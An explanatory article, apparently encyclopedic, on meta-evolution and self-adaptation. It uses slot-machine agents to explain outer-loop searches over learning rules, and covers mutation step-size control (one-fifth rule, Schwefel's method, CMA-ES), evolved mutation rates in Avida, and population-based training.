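# Meta-evolution and self-adaptive learning rules: using an outer search to tune the algorithm that trains agents

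## Two loops: an agent that learns and a search that changes how it learns

Meta-evolution uses evolutionary search to improve a procedure that itself learns or searches. Often that procedure is a learning rule, which determines how a computer program uses experience to improve its behaviour. People usually write the rule by hand, choose its settings by trial and error, and keep both fixed during training. Meta-evolution automates this work by training many programs under different variants of the rule, measuring how well each program performs after training, and keeping the variants that did best. In a related method, self-adaptation, each candidate solution carries its own settings, so selection acts on the solution and its settings together.

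### An agent and two slot machines

Most work on learned learning rules concerns reinforcement learning, in which an *agent* learns by trial and error from a numerical score called a *reward*. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward. Its *policy* maps situations to actions, and its *parameters* are the stored numbers that determine the policy. A large agent may have millions of parameters, the weights of a neural network, but two are enough to show how learning works.

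Take an agent that faces two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin on 75% of pulls and machine B on 25%, but the agent starts without this knowledge. It stores an estimate of each machine's average payout, and these two estimates are its parameters. Its policy is to pull the machine with the higher estimate most of the time and the other one now and then, since an agent that never tries the other machine cannot find out that its first impression was wrong. After each pull it corrects the estimate for the machine it has just played:

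$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the estimate, $r$ is the reward, and $\alpha$ is the *step size*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the step size is 0.1. A pull of A that pays a coin raises its estimate to 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64. If the next pull pays nothing, the estimate drops to 0.576, and A still leads. With a step size of 0.5, the same two pulls take the estimate to 0.8 and then to 0.4, so one unlucky pull makes the agent switch to B, the worse machine. The larger step size can work better if the casino swaps the two payout rates every few minutes, because an agent with the smaller one would keep playing A after it had become the worse machine.

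In most tasks, an action may bring a reward much later, so agents usually maximise a *return*, the sum of rewards in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The setting $\gamma$ is called the *discount factor*. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now; at 0.99, it counts for about 0.90. The discount factor hardly matters for the slot machines, because no pull changes what later pulls can earn. The step size and discount factor are both *hyperparameters*, settings that affect how the agent learns but are not changed by that learning.

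### The outer problem as a formula

A person or a program has to choose the 0.1. The *inner loop* is the training of one agent on one task under a given learning rule. The *outer loop* is a slower search that changes the rule or its settings based on how well inner loops turn out, and whatever it adjusts is called a *meta-parameter*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as running over the examples of one task and the outer loop as running over a set of tasks.

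Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, state the outer problem as a single maximisation, which shortens to:

$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E},\,\theta_0}\,[\,G\,]$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $G$ is the return that the agent can expect at the end of its training, or "lifetime", after $N$ updates have carried its parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_N$.
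- $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters at the start, a random draw from the distribution $p(\theta_0)$.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment, or task, a random draw from the distribution of tasks $p(\mathcal{E})$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over both draws, the task and the starting point.
- $\eta$ stands for the meta-parameters, and $\arg\max$ picks the value of $\eta$ with the highest average. That value is $\eta^{*}$.

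In the slot machine example, $\eta$ could be the step size, a task would be a pair of payout rates, and $G$ would be the number of coins a trained agent can expect to win.

The meta-parameters $\eta$ affect $G$ only through the updates that lead from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_N$, so the search normally has to train agents to find out how a change in $\eta$ affects $G$. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that the inner loop cannot alter the outer loop's choice during training.

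The score in the brackets, the *meta-objective*, is a design choice. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes one version that counts only the later episodes of a lifetime and another that counts from the first step. With the first version, an agent can try bad machines in the early episodes without lowering its score. With the second, any coins lost while exploring lower the score, so the outer loop will settle on more cautious rules.

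A search can't average over infinitely many tasks, so it scores each candidate on a sample. *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies* (Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst, 2012) studied this same two-machine problem and scored each candidate on 100 pairs of machines with 100 runs per pair, so each score required 10,000 simulated lifetimes. It then tested the winners on 10,000 new pairs. Running that many lifetimes is easy with slot machines but not with a robot or a video game. As Beck and colleagues describe it, meta-learning uses far more data up front to get an agent that later learns from little data, and the resulting rule may suit a narrower range of tasks. People still have to build the training tasks and decide what form the rule may take, though they no longer write the rule itself.

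### How evolutionary search works

One way to search for $\eta^{*}$ is evolutionary search, which keeps a *population* of candidates and gives each a *fitness* score. *Selection* copies the fitter candidates and removes the least fit, and *mutation* makes small random changes to the copies. Some versions also mix two parents, which is called *crossover*. Each round is called a generation, and the search runs for many generations. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it works on formulas and programs as well as on numbers. When the learning rule is a smooth function of its meta-parameters, an outer loop can instead follow the *meta-gradient*, the derivative of later performance with respect to those meta-parameters.

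Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated the evolution of slot-machine players much like the one above. Each of 1,000 agents had a genome of five numbers. Two were step sizes, one for results better than the agent's estimate and one for results worse. The other three governed how sharply choices followed the estimates and how strongly the agent tended to repeat its past choices. Each agent made 160 pulls, and its fitness was the share of pulls it spent on the better machine. In each of 200 generations, the worst 50 agents left no descendants, the best 50 left two each, and the rest left one each.

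On machines that paid 25% and 75% of the time, with a new pair every 20 pulls, the populations levelled off at about 80% of pulls on the better machine. In all 100 repetitions, the agents evolved a larger step size for good surprises than for bad ones, which biased their estimates. But fitness depended on how many good choices an agent made, not on how accurate its estimates were. Hoxha and colleagues argue that the bias helps by widening the gap between the two estimates, so that a few chance losses are less likely to change the agent's choice.

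The result did not hold for every casino. When the machines paid 45% and 95%, only 36% of repetitions produced the optimistic bias. When the payout rates swapped 31 times in a lifetime, none did, and average step sizes rose as swaps became more frequent. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) reports a similar dependence in a different simulation, where the evolved learning rate grew with the distance between the two environments an agent might meet and shrank as rewards became noisier. More frequent switching raised the rate up to a point, then lowered it. The best step size therefore depends on $p(\mathcal{E})$, and the choice of training tasks largely determines it.

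The slot-machine experiment provides limited evidence about evolution as a search method, because its comparisons between casinos used a search that could not create new genomes. Hoxha and colleagues began with a thousand random genomes and switched mutation off, to keep the search from getting stuck near an arbitrary starting point, so the winners had to come from that initial thousand. Selecting from a random sample is adequate for tuning five numbers, but it would not work for a thousand.

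### What the outer loop can change

Outer loops differ most in how much of the learning rule they can change. The most limited kind tunes a fixed setting by trying many values of $\alpha$ and keeping the one that lets the agent win the most coins. A slightly more flexible kind tunes a schedule. For example, the step size might start at 0.5 and shrink as pulls accumulate, with the outer loop choosing the starting value and the rate of decline.

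The outer loop can also rewrite the formula. Suppose it can alter the expression $\alpha(r-Q)$ and use one more variable, $n$, the number of times the agent has pulled that machine, counting the latest pull. A mutation that replaces $\alpha$ with $1/n$ turns the estimate into the average of all payouts so far. A second mutation changes $1/n$ to $1/(n+2)$. If the estimate starts at 0.5, then after $n$ pulls it equals (wins + 1)/(n + 2), which is the correct expected payout rate when all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. The "2" in the evolved formula thus reflects a fact about the whole distribution of tasks, which the search could not have learned from a single pair of machines.

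That evolution is invented, but Maes and colleagues did something close to it. They kept the estimate as a plain average and searched for the part of the rule that picks a machine. Their baseline was UCB1, a standard hand-designed method that plays the machine with the highest value of $\bar r + \sqrt{C \ln t / n}$, where $\bar r$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n$ is the number of times it has been played, $t$ is the total number of pulls and $C$ is usually 2. The second term is a bonus for machines the agent has seldom tried. They measured regret, the number of coins lost compared with always playing the better machine.

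| What the search set | Rule for choosing a machine | Mean regret over 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | UCB1 with $C = 2$ | 20.1 |
| Nothing | UCB1-Tuned, a refined hand-designed formula | 5.43 |
| One constant | UCB1 with $C = 0.187$ | 4.91 |
| A short formula | $\bar r + 3/(n+2)$ | 4.16 |
| 81 coefficients | A polynomial in four statistics | 3.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning a single number, and even that gain overstates what the search contributed, because people had already written a formula that reached a regret of 5.43 with nothing to tune. Letting the search rewrite the formula cut regret by about another 15%. The rule with 81 coefficients did slightly better still, but nobody can read it.

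Maes and colleagues searched for formulas without an evolutionary algorithm. They listed about 33.5 million formulas of up to seven symbols, discarded the invalid ones, and merged those that always made the same choices, which left 99,020. They then treated each formula as a slot machine and used a bandit algorithm to decide which to give more trials. They found the tuned constant and the 81 coefficients with a relative of evolutionary search that draws a population from a bell curve and refits the curve to the best quarter.

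The same experiment shows how closely a rule can fit the conditions under which it was found. For lifetimes of ten pulls, the best formula was $\sqrt{n}\,(\bar r - 1/2)$. Once a machine's average is above one half, this score tends to rise the more the agent plays it, so the agent settles on the first decent machine it finds, which is sensible with only ten pulls. Over 1,000 pulls, the formula's regret was 14.7, more than three times that of the formula found for the longer lifetime.

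The outer loop can vary even more of the learning rule when the rule is a neural network. The network takes inputs such as the reward and the agent's current predictions and outputs the change to make, and its weights are the meta-parameters. DiscoRL, published in 2025, is a prominent example. A network can also replace only part of the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes learned rules by the part of training they replace, which may be the loss function (the quantity the agent's updates reduce) or the optimiser (the step that converts the slope of the loss into new parameters).

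In the most extreme case, the search also changes its own procedure. In the slot-machine experiment, this would mean evolving the 5% cull or the size of the mutations along with the players. Schmidhuber proposed using evolution to improve a learning method in 1987, and Hospedales and colleagues treat that work as the start of the literature on learning to learn.

Giving the search more freedom lets it find better rules, but also more rules that suit the training tasks by accident. Maes and colleagues saw something like overfitting when they made the set of candidates too large, even on a problem with two machines and an unlimited supply of practice tasks.

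### Transfer learning and learned starting points

Two neighbouring methods also use past tasks to speed up new ones. One is transfer learning, in which an agent trains on one task and carries its parameters to the next. A slot-machine player would enter a second casino with the estimates 0.75 and 0.25 from the first. This helps if the casinos are alike and hurts if they aren't, but the first round of training never measured how good those estimates were as a starting point. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish transfer learning from meta-learning by this missing measure, the meta-objective. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook. Engineers can train it in one kitchen and adjust it in the customer's, but then the initial training isn't optimized for the later adjustment. An outer loop would train the robot across many kitchens and score it on how well it adapts to each. *A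 Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) acknowledges that the boundary has blurred over time but keeps the same criterion, an explicit objective over a distribution of tasks.

The other neighbour, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), does have a meta-objective. It looks for starting weights from which ordinary training is fast. As Beck and colleagues describe it, the agent collects data with the starting weights, takes a standard gradient step, and collects a second batch with the new weights. The outer loop then shifts the *starting* weights in the direction that would have raised the second batch's score. For the slot machines, MAML might find that both estimates should start at 0.9, so that each machine's payouts fall short of its estimate and the agent tries both. The outer loop does not change the update $\alpha(r-Q)$, which a human designed.

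In the two-loop formula, Oh and colleagues average over the starting weights $\theta_0$, while in MAML the outer search chooses them. Oh and colleagues object that such methods do not clearly separate the agent from the algorithm, which ties what the search finds to one agent architecture. An agent whose network has a different shape cannot use MAML's starting weights, whereas the update $(r-Q)/(n+2)$ works unchanged for an agent choosing among ten machines.

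## Self-adaptation: mutation sizes that evolve along with the solution

Evolutionary search has hyperparameters, such as mutation size, population size and the share of candidates that survives each generation. *Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, 1999) distinguishes two ways of setting them. *Tuning* means finding good values before a run and keeping them fixed, while *control* means changing them during the run. Tuning is laborious because the settings interact, so adjusting them one at a time can miss good combinations, and there are too many combinations to try them all. A fixed value may also be wrong for part of the run, since large mutations help the search explore early on and small ones help it refine solutions later.

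Eiben and colleagues illustrate three kinds of control with the mutation *step size*, $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the random change to each variable. Unlike the slot-machine player's $\alpha$, this step size sets how far an offspring is from its parent.

- *Deterministic* control follows a schedule, such as $\sigma(t) = 1 - 0.9\,t/T$, where $t$ is the current generation and $T$ the last one. The step size falls from 1 to 0.1 however well or badly the search is going.
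- *Adaptive* control uses a rule that a person has written and that takes feedback from the search.
- *Self-adaptive* control puts $\sigma$ into each candidate's genome, so that it evolves along with the solution.

### The one-fifth rule

The classic adaptive method is Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule. It belongs to evolution strategies, a family of search methods that students at the Technical University of Berlin devised in the 1960s. The students first used them to improve physical objects by experiment, including a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow (Beyer and Schwefel, *Evolution strategies*, 2002). The simplest version makes small random changes to all the variables of a single parent and keeps the result if it is no worse than the parent.

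A fixed step size works badly in this scheme. Beyer and Schwefel show a run that minimises the sum of the squares of ten variables, each starting at 10, with $\sigma = 1$ throughout. The score improves quickly and then almost stops, because close to the optimum nearly every step of that size overshoots. About half of very small steps succeed, since a tiny random move on a smooth surface is as likely to go up as down, but each success gains almost nothing. Rechenberg called the useful range of step sizes between these extremes the "evolution window".

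The success rate therefore indicates whether the step size is too large or too small. Rechenberg calculated the rate that gives the fastest progress on two very different test problems. It was about 0.27 on a bowl-shaped function like the one above and about 0.184 in a narrow corridor, and he proposed one fifth as a compromise. If $p_s$ is the share of successes over a recent batch of mutations, the rule is:

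$$\sigma \leftarrow \begin{cases}\sigma/a & \text{if } p_s > 1/5\\ \sigma\cdot a & \text{if } p_s < 1/5\\ \sigma & \text{if } p_s = 1/5\end{cases}$$

Schwefel recommended setting $a$ between 0.85 and 1. With $a = 0.85$, a batch of 30 mutations with nine successes would raise a step size of 1 to about 1.18.

The rule controls only one number, the step size, and other kinds of evolution strategy have different ideal success rates. It also assumes that sufficiently small steps succeed more than a fifth of the time. When they don't, the rule keeps shrinking the step size and the search can stall.

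### Schwefel's log-normal method

Schwefel replaced the fixed factor with a random one and gave each candidate its own step size. A candidate is now a pair, the solution $y$ and its step size $\sigma$. Producing an offspring takes two operations, in this order:

$$\sigma' = \sigma\,e^{\tau\xi}, \qquad y' = y + \sigma' z$$

Here $\xi$ is one draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $z$ is a list of $N$ such draws, one for each variable. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast step sizes can change, and Beyer and Schwefel suggest $1/\sqrt{N}$ as a first guess. Multiplying $\sigma$ by a random factor keeps it positive and makes its changes proportional to its current value, which suits a search whose ideal step size shrinks in proportion to its distance from the optimum.

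Take the ten-variable problem again, with a parent at distance 10 from the optimum. Its score is 100, and lower is better. Its step size is 2, and $\tau = 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$. The parent has four offspring, and the best of them replaces it. Let $x$ be the part of $z$ that points straight at the optimum, and $\lVert z\rVert^2$ the squared length of $z$, which averages 10. An offspring's score is then

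$$100 - 20\,\sigma' x + \sigma'^2\,\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

The second term is the gain from moving towards the optimum. The third is the cost of moving at all, mostly in the nine directions that don't help. These are four invented but plausible sets of draws:

| Offspring | $\xi$ | New step size $\sigma'$ | $x$ | $\lVert z\rVert^2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 1.37 | 0.9 | 10 | 94 |
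| B | 0.8 | 2.58 | 1.1 | 10 | 110 |
| C | −0.3 | 1.82 | 0.2 | 8 | 119 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.27 | −0.7 | 11 | 188 |

Offspring A wins and becomes the next parent, with a step size of 1.37, down from 2. B moved in a better direction than A and would have scored 89 with A's step size, but its own step size was too large. With $\lVert z\rVert^2 = 10$, the score is lowest when $\sigma'$ equals $x$, and the best of four draws of $x$ averages about 1, so a good step size here is close to 1. Selection has moved $\sigma$ toward that value.

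The score depends only on where an offspring lands, so selection acts on the step size only indirectly. A good step size spreads by hitch-hiking, because it tends to produce good solutions and is inherited along with them. In a single generation, luck can easily outweigh this tendency. If A had drawn $x = 0$, it would have scored 119, B would have won, and the step size would have risen to 2.58.

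Hitch-hiking also explains why the step size has to mutate first. If each offspring instead moved with the parent's step size of 2 and received its new step size afterwards, the four new values would have no influence on the four scores, and the winner's value would be random. The step size would then drift randomly from generation to generation if there were a single parent, although with several parents selection could still act on the differences between their step sizes, one generation late.

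Beyer and Schwefel add that there should be at least $1/p_s$ offspring for each surviving parent, or roughly four or five at Rechenberg's success rates. With fewer, selection favours small steps, because they succeed more often. Schwefel also introduced a version that discards all parents after each generation, even when they are better than their offspring. This version can lose good solutions, but it prevents a parent with a good position and a bad step size from surviving indefinitely.

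Some settings cannot evolve in this way. Eiben and colleagues consider a constrained problem where the score to minimise is $f(x) + W \cdot \text{penalty}(x)$ and $W$ is the weight on broken constraints. If each candidate carried its own $W$, a mutation that lowered $W$ would improve the score of a candidate that broke constraints, even though the solution was no better. They call this a way for evolution to "cheat". Step sizes do not allow this because they do not appear in the score.

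### Statistics in place of inheritance

The luck in the worked example becomes a serious problem when there are many settings to learn. Hansen and Ostermeier (2001), in *Completely Derandomized Self-Adaptation in Evolution Strategies*, point out that two step sizes may differ only slightly in their chances of producing a survivor, so selection between them is very noisy. Larger mutations of $\sigma$ would make the differences easier to detect, but would also make the inherited value vary more from one generation to the next. In their experience, the number of parents has to grow in proportion to the number of settings. Selection also favours the step size most likely to produce a survivor, which is not always the one that makes the fastest progress. Hansen and Ostermeier give this as one reason inherited step sizes often end up too small.

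*Cumulative step-size adaptation* avoids the problem by calculating $\sigma$ from the steps that selection has already accepted. It keeps a running sum of them, the evolution path $v$:

$$v \leftarrow (1-c)\,v + \sqrt{c(2-c)\,\mu}\;\frac{\bar z}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left[\frac{\lVert v\rVert - \chi_N}{D\,\chi_N}\right]$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the $\mu$ best mutations in the latest generation, $c$ sets how quickly old steps fade from the sum, and $D$ damps changes in $\sigma$. The constant $\chi_N$ is the path's average length under random selection, about 3.08 in ten dimensions. Steps in the same direction lengthen the path, which suggests that the search could cover the distance in fewer, larger steps, so $\sigma$ rises. If the steps cancel one another, the path is shorter and $\sigma$ falls. With $D = \sqrt{10}$, a path of length 4 raises $\sigma$ by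 about 10%.

Hansen and Ostermeier's *covariance matrix adaptation*, or CMA-ES, adapts the shape of the mutation distribution as well as its size. Suppose good solutions lie along a narrow diagonal valley. Mutations that spread equally in all directions would mostly hit the walls, so a long, thin cloud of mutations along the valley works better. Describing such a cloud in $N$ dimensions takes $N(N+1)/2$ numbers, or 55 in ten dimensions. CMA-ES adjusts these numbers to make mutations like the recently successful ones more likely, again using an evolution path.

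How much CMA-ES helps depends on the problem. Hansen and Ostermeier found that it performed about as well as a strategy without covariance matrix adaptation on perfectly scaled functions, where all directions matter equally. They report that it was three to ten times faster on moderately mis-scaled functions, and usually several orders of magnitude faster on badly scaled functions whose variables also interact.

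Hansen and Ostermeier call CMA-ES self-adaptation, but under Eiben and colleagues' definitions it is adaptive control, because a formula changes the settings and the candidates do not carry them. CMA-ES therefore improved on evolved settings by relying more on human designers, who worked out what could be learned from the accepted steps about the next ones and wrote that into the update.

### When the step size shrinks too soon

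Both the one-fifth rule and self-adaptation favor whatever works at the moment. This can trap the search at a local optimum, a solution better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. Rudolph (2001) proved in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence* that a search may stay there even if it runs forever.

Suppose a search over one variable sits at a local optimum at 0, and the only better solutions lie between 5 and 7. Its step size starts at 3 and shrinks by 15% after each failure. The first mutation has a 3.8% chance of landing in the better region, the second 2.2%, the third 1.0%, and the sixth less than 0.01%. These chances shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the search has only about a 7% chance of ever escaping. With the step size fixed at 3, every mutation would have the same 3.8% chance, and the search would escape within 100 attempts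 about 98% of the time.

Rudolph's proof covers any number of variables, but only under three conditions. The search must be *elitist*, meaning only a better offspring can replace the parent. Its step size must follow something like the one-fifth rule and fall by a constant factor after failures. The random changes to different variables must be independent. Under these conditions, the search can fail with bell-curve mutations or with mutations from the Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps far more often. The proof does not cover Schwefel's version with discarded parents. Rudolph saw no obvious reason why non-elitist searches should behave differently, but left the question open.

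The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem to. Rudolph (1999), in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, notes that many searches without self-adaptation are certain to find the global optimum but may take impossibly long. Self-adaptive searches converge quickly once in the right region, so restarting them from different points may be good enough. A minimum step size also restores the guarantee for elitist searches under mild conditions. The later paper suggests another remedy, which is to add one offspring per generation whose mutation has a fixed distribution, so that long jumps never become negligibly rare.

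### Mutation rates among digital organisms

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested the same weakness in Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each run started with 3,600 identical organisms with genomes of 100 instructions. An organism's running speed doubled with each of 77 logic functions it evolved the ability to compute, so it reproduced faster. The experiment studied the mutation *rate*, the average number of instructions that change per copy, rather than the size of a change. The rate evolved much as Schwefel's step sizes do, through random multiplication and inheritance.

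Clune and colleagues first looked for the best fixed mutation rate by testing 15 values between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome, running each 50 times for about 15,000 generations. The best was about 4.6. They then let the rate evolve, starting either well above or well below that value. At the best fixed rate, final fitness averaged $10^{14.45}$ times the ancestor's (about 48 doublings). When the rate evolved, final fitness averaged only $10^{4.61}$ times the ancestor's from a high start (about 15 doublings) and $10^{1.23}$ times from a low one (about 4 doublings).

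Populations that started with mutation rates above the best rate evolved down to it and then below it. The result held when the researchers changed the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions, the stability of the environment and the way rates mutated.

Direct contests showed why. Organisms with the best long-term mutation rate competed against otherwise identical ones that did not mutate. The non-mutating organisms drove their rivals extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations, although they could never improve. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a high mutation rate harms a lineage in every generation. Useful mutations are rare, and the lineage may die out before one appears. *Hitch-hiking* can spread a good mutation rate only after that rate has produced a useful mutation.

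If this explanation is right, the evolved rate should depend on how long useful mutations take to appear. Clune and colleagues tested this in a simpler world, where fitness depended only on how many of ten positions held a certain instruction. Every 300 generations, the environment switched between rewarding more of these instructions and rewarding fewer. When each added instruction brought an immediate gain, or the gap between gains was narrow, evolution found a nearly optimal mutation rate and did slightly better than the best fixed rate. With a wider gap, organisms had to cross a "valley" of low fitness to reach a higher peak. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell.

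In 250 contests between the best mutation rate for one such valley, 0.24, and a lower rate of 0.06, every organism started on the low peak. The higher rate took over in 149 contests and the lower one in 24, with the rest undecided after 300 generations. Another set of contests removed the wait for a lineage to cross the valley by starting a single high-rate organism on the far side. The higher rate then won 242 contests and the lower one none. The higher rate won most contests even with the wait, but every change of season brings another wait and another chance for a low-rate lineage to take over. Once it has, useful mutations become rarer still and the next wait is longer.

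These experiments give the strongest evidence that self-adaptation can fail because of what it rewards, since the same mechanism worked well when useful mutations were easy to reach. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is why self-adaptive rates did well on toy problems and poorly on harder ones. They conclude that a high fixed rate will often do better on complex problems, though the best rate depends on the problem, and finding it in Avida took 750 long runs. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (2022) gives the same explanation for vanishing mutation rates and proposes judging each rate by the best result in a group of mutants, so that one rare success can outweigh many failures.

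### Competition between whole populations

A nested scheme gives each setting a longer trial. An outer loop assigns different settings to whole populations, lets each population evolve for a while, and selects among the populations by their results. *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1986) used one genetic algorithm to tune the settings of another. Genetic algorithms are evolutionary searches that rely heavily on crossover and traditionally store candidates as strings of bits.

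Eiben and colleagues report that the best settings found by the outer search depended on the meta-objective, the measure of performance it optimized. For one measure, the best settings were a population of 30 and a crossover probability of 0.95, while for another they were 80 and 0.45. The mutation probability was 0.01 in both cases, ten times the value De Jong had earlier recommended after experiments by hand. Eiben and colleagues regard the search for settings that suit all problems as hopeless.

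Grefenstette's outer loop tuned settings before use, whereas Rechenberg's nested evolution strategies, or *meta-evolution strategies*, can adjust them during a run. In a simple version, two populations start from the same solution, one with the current step size multiplied by 1.2 and the other with it divided by 1.2. They evolve separately for a set number of generations, called the isolation period. The outer loop then keeps the better solution and the step size that produced it, and repeats the process from there.

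Nested schemes can also adjust population size, which is hard to judge from a single candidate. In *Controlling Population Size and Mutation Strength by Meta-ES under Fitness Noise*, Beyer and Hellwig (2013) ran four populations at a time on a problem with noisy scores, one for each combination of two population sizes and two step sizes. Each population received the same number of evaluations, so the larger ones ran for fewer generations. The outer loop first raised the number of parents from 4 to the permitted maximum of 256, which averages out more of the noise, and then reduced the step size.

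The isolation period determines what the outer loop can detect. Beyer and Hellwig (2012), in *Mutation Strength Control by Meta-ES on the Sharp Ridge*, studied a landscape where a search can make quick but limited gains by moving towards the central line of a ridge, or unlimited gains by moving along it. Larger steps cover more ground along the ridge but scatter the population further from the line. In 1,000 dimensions, with ten offspring per generation, their theory predicted a critical isolation period of 3,821 generations. With a period of 7,641 generations, the outer loop kept raising the step size and the search kept improving. With 1,911, the outer loop kept lowering the step size, and the search approached the central line and stalled.

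Outer loops that follow gradients can have the same problem, which is called short-horizon bias in that setting. Longer trials fix it on the ridge, but at the critical length, a single comparison between two populations takes about 76,000 evaluations and only determines whether to raise or lower one number by a fifth. Beyer and Hellwig found that the total number of evaluations matters more than the number of generations, so larger populations on parallel computers can shorten the running time, though they don't reduce the amount of computation.

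## Adjusting hyperparameters while the agent trains: populations and meta-gradients

Nested schemes require long trials, which are rarely practical for a large neural network that can take weeks to train even once. Two kinds of method shorten the search by changing hyperparameters during training. Population-based training compares agents training in parallel and copies the better ones. Meta-gradient methods use a single agent and calculate how a small change in a hyperparameter would have altered the result of its latest update.

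Both kinds usually tune neural networks, which learn by *gradient descent*. The program measures a loss, computes its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight), and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Here the step size is usually called the *learning rate*.

### Population-based training

Random search trains many agents at once with different settings and keeps the best. It takes no longer than one training run, but much of the computation goes to agents with poor settings. Sequential methods use the results of finished runs to choose the settings for the next ones, so they waste less computation but take many runs in a row. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the method, known as PBT, worked like this:

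1. Start 10 to 80 agents, each with its own random weights and hyperparameters.
2. Train each agent by gradient descent for one to ten million steps.
3. Score each agent by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
4. If an agent is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random agent from the top 20%.
5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and go back to training.

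When training ends, the best agent in the population is the output. Each agent carries its own hyperparameters, as Schwefel's candidates carry their step sizes, and good settings again spread because they are copied along with successful agents. Unlike in Schwefel's method, gradient descent improves the agents' weights between rounds of selection, and each copy inherits its parent's trained weights.

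Copying the weights along with the settings also turns PBT's result into a schedule. In an invented run with four agents, only the learning rate varies, and the worst agent copies the best after each round. Each cell gives an agent's learning rate and its score at the end of the round.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010, scores 40 | 0.0010, scores 55 | 0.0010, scores 62 |
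| B | 0.0004, scores 25 | 0.0004, scores 45 | 0.0004, scores 58 |
| C | 0.0002, scores 15 | 0.0002, scores 30 | copy of D at 0.00064, scores 75 |
| D | 0.0030, scores 5 | copy of A at 0.0008, scores 60 | 0.0008, scores 70 |

C wins, but its weights were trained first in A at a rate of 0.0010, then in D at 0.0008, and finally in C at 0.00064. The winning network was therefore trained on a falling schedule that nobody specified. Searching for such schedules directly would be impractical, since five possible rates over ten rounds already allow 9,765,625 of them. PBT instead extends only the schedules that have worked so far.

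Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search using the same number of agents and training steps. PBT raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D tasks such as mazes, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On six StarCraft II mini-games, scores rose only from 36% to 39%. PBT can select models by a score that gradient descent can't optimise, so they also used it to select translation models by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. BLEU on the test set rose from 22.30, for a baseline that people had already tuned heavily, to 22.65. The learning rate in that run started low, jumped about a thousandfold and then decayed, much like the schedule experts had designed by hand.

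The hyperparameter schedule itself contributed to these gains. On DeepMind Lab, agents trained from the start with the hyperparameters PBT had reached by the end did worse than agents trained with full PBT. Copying weights alone gave part of the improvement, and combining it with hyperparameter tuning gave the most. Populations of ten or fewer were unreliable, while 20 to 40 agents gave consistent gains.

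### Selecting too often

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that PBT is greedy, since an agent survives only if it is ahead now. Lowering the learning rate, for example, usually improves the score at once, because smaller steps reduce the random jitter in the weights, but it slows later learning. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that PBT often cuts the learning rate too early for this reason and ends with a poor result. Evolved mutation rates in Avida fell too low in much the same way. The 2021 paper's method considers how fast agents are improving as well as how well they score, and it matched a hand-tuned schedule on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark.

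*Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (2020) introduced PB2, which replaces random multiplication by 0.8 or 1.2 with a statistical model. PB2 fits the model to the results so far and uses it to choose new settings, balancing promising values against untested ones. This makes small populations more useful. PB2 also has a mathematical guarantee that the average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero as the search goes on.

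Better choices of settings do not cure the greediness, however. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained simulated bodies to walk and run, using 32 agents per method and tuning the learning rate and the weight on a bonus for varied actions. Selection took place every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or close to it on most tasks. After a billion, it was clearly behind on four of the five, and PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, although its designers meant it for smaller populations. These are typical scores over seven runs after a billion steps:

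| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequency PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT reached 3,822 after 50 million steps and gained almost nothing over the next 950 million. Random search never copies an agent or changes a setting, so it must be ahead because PBT's selection hurts PBT's results.

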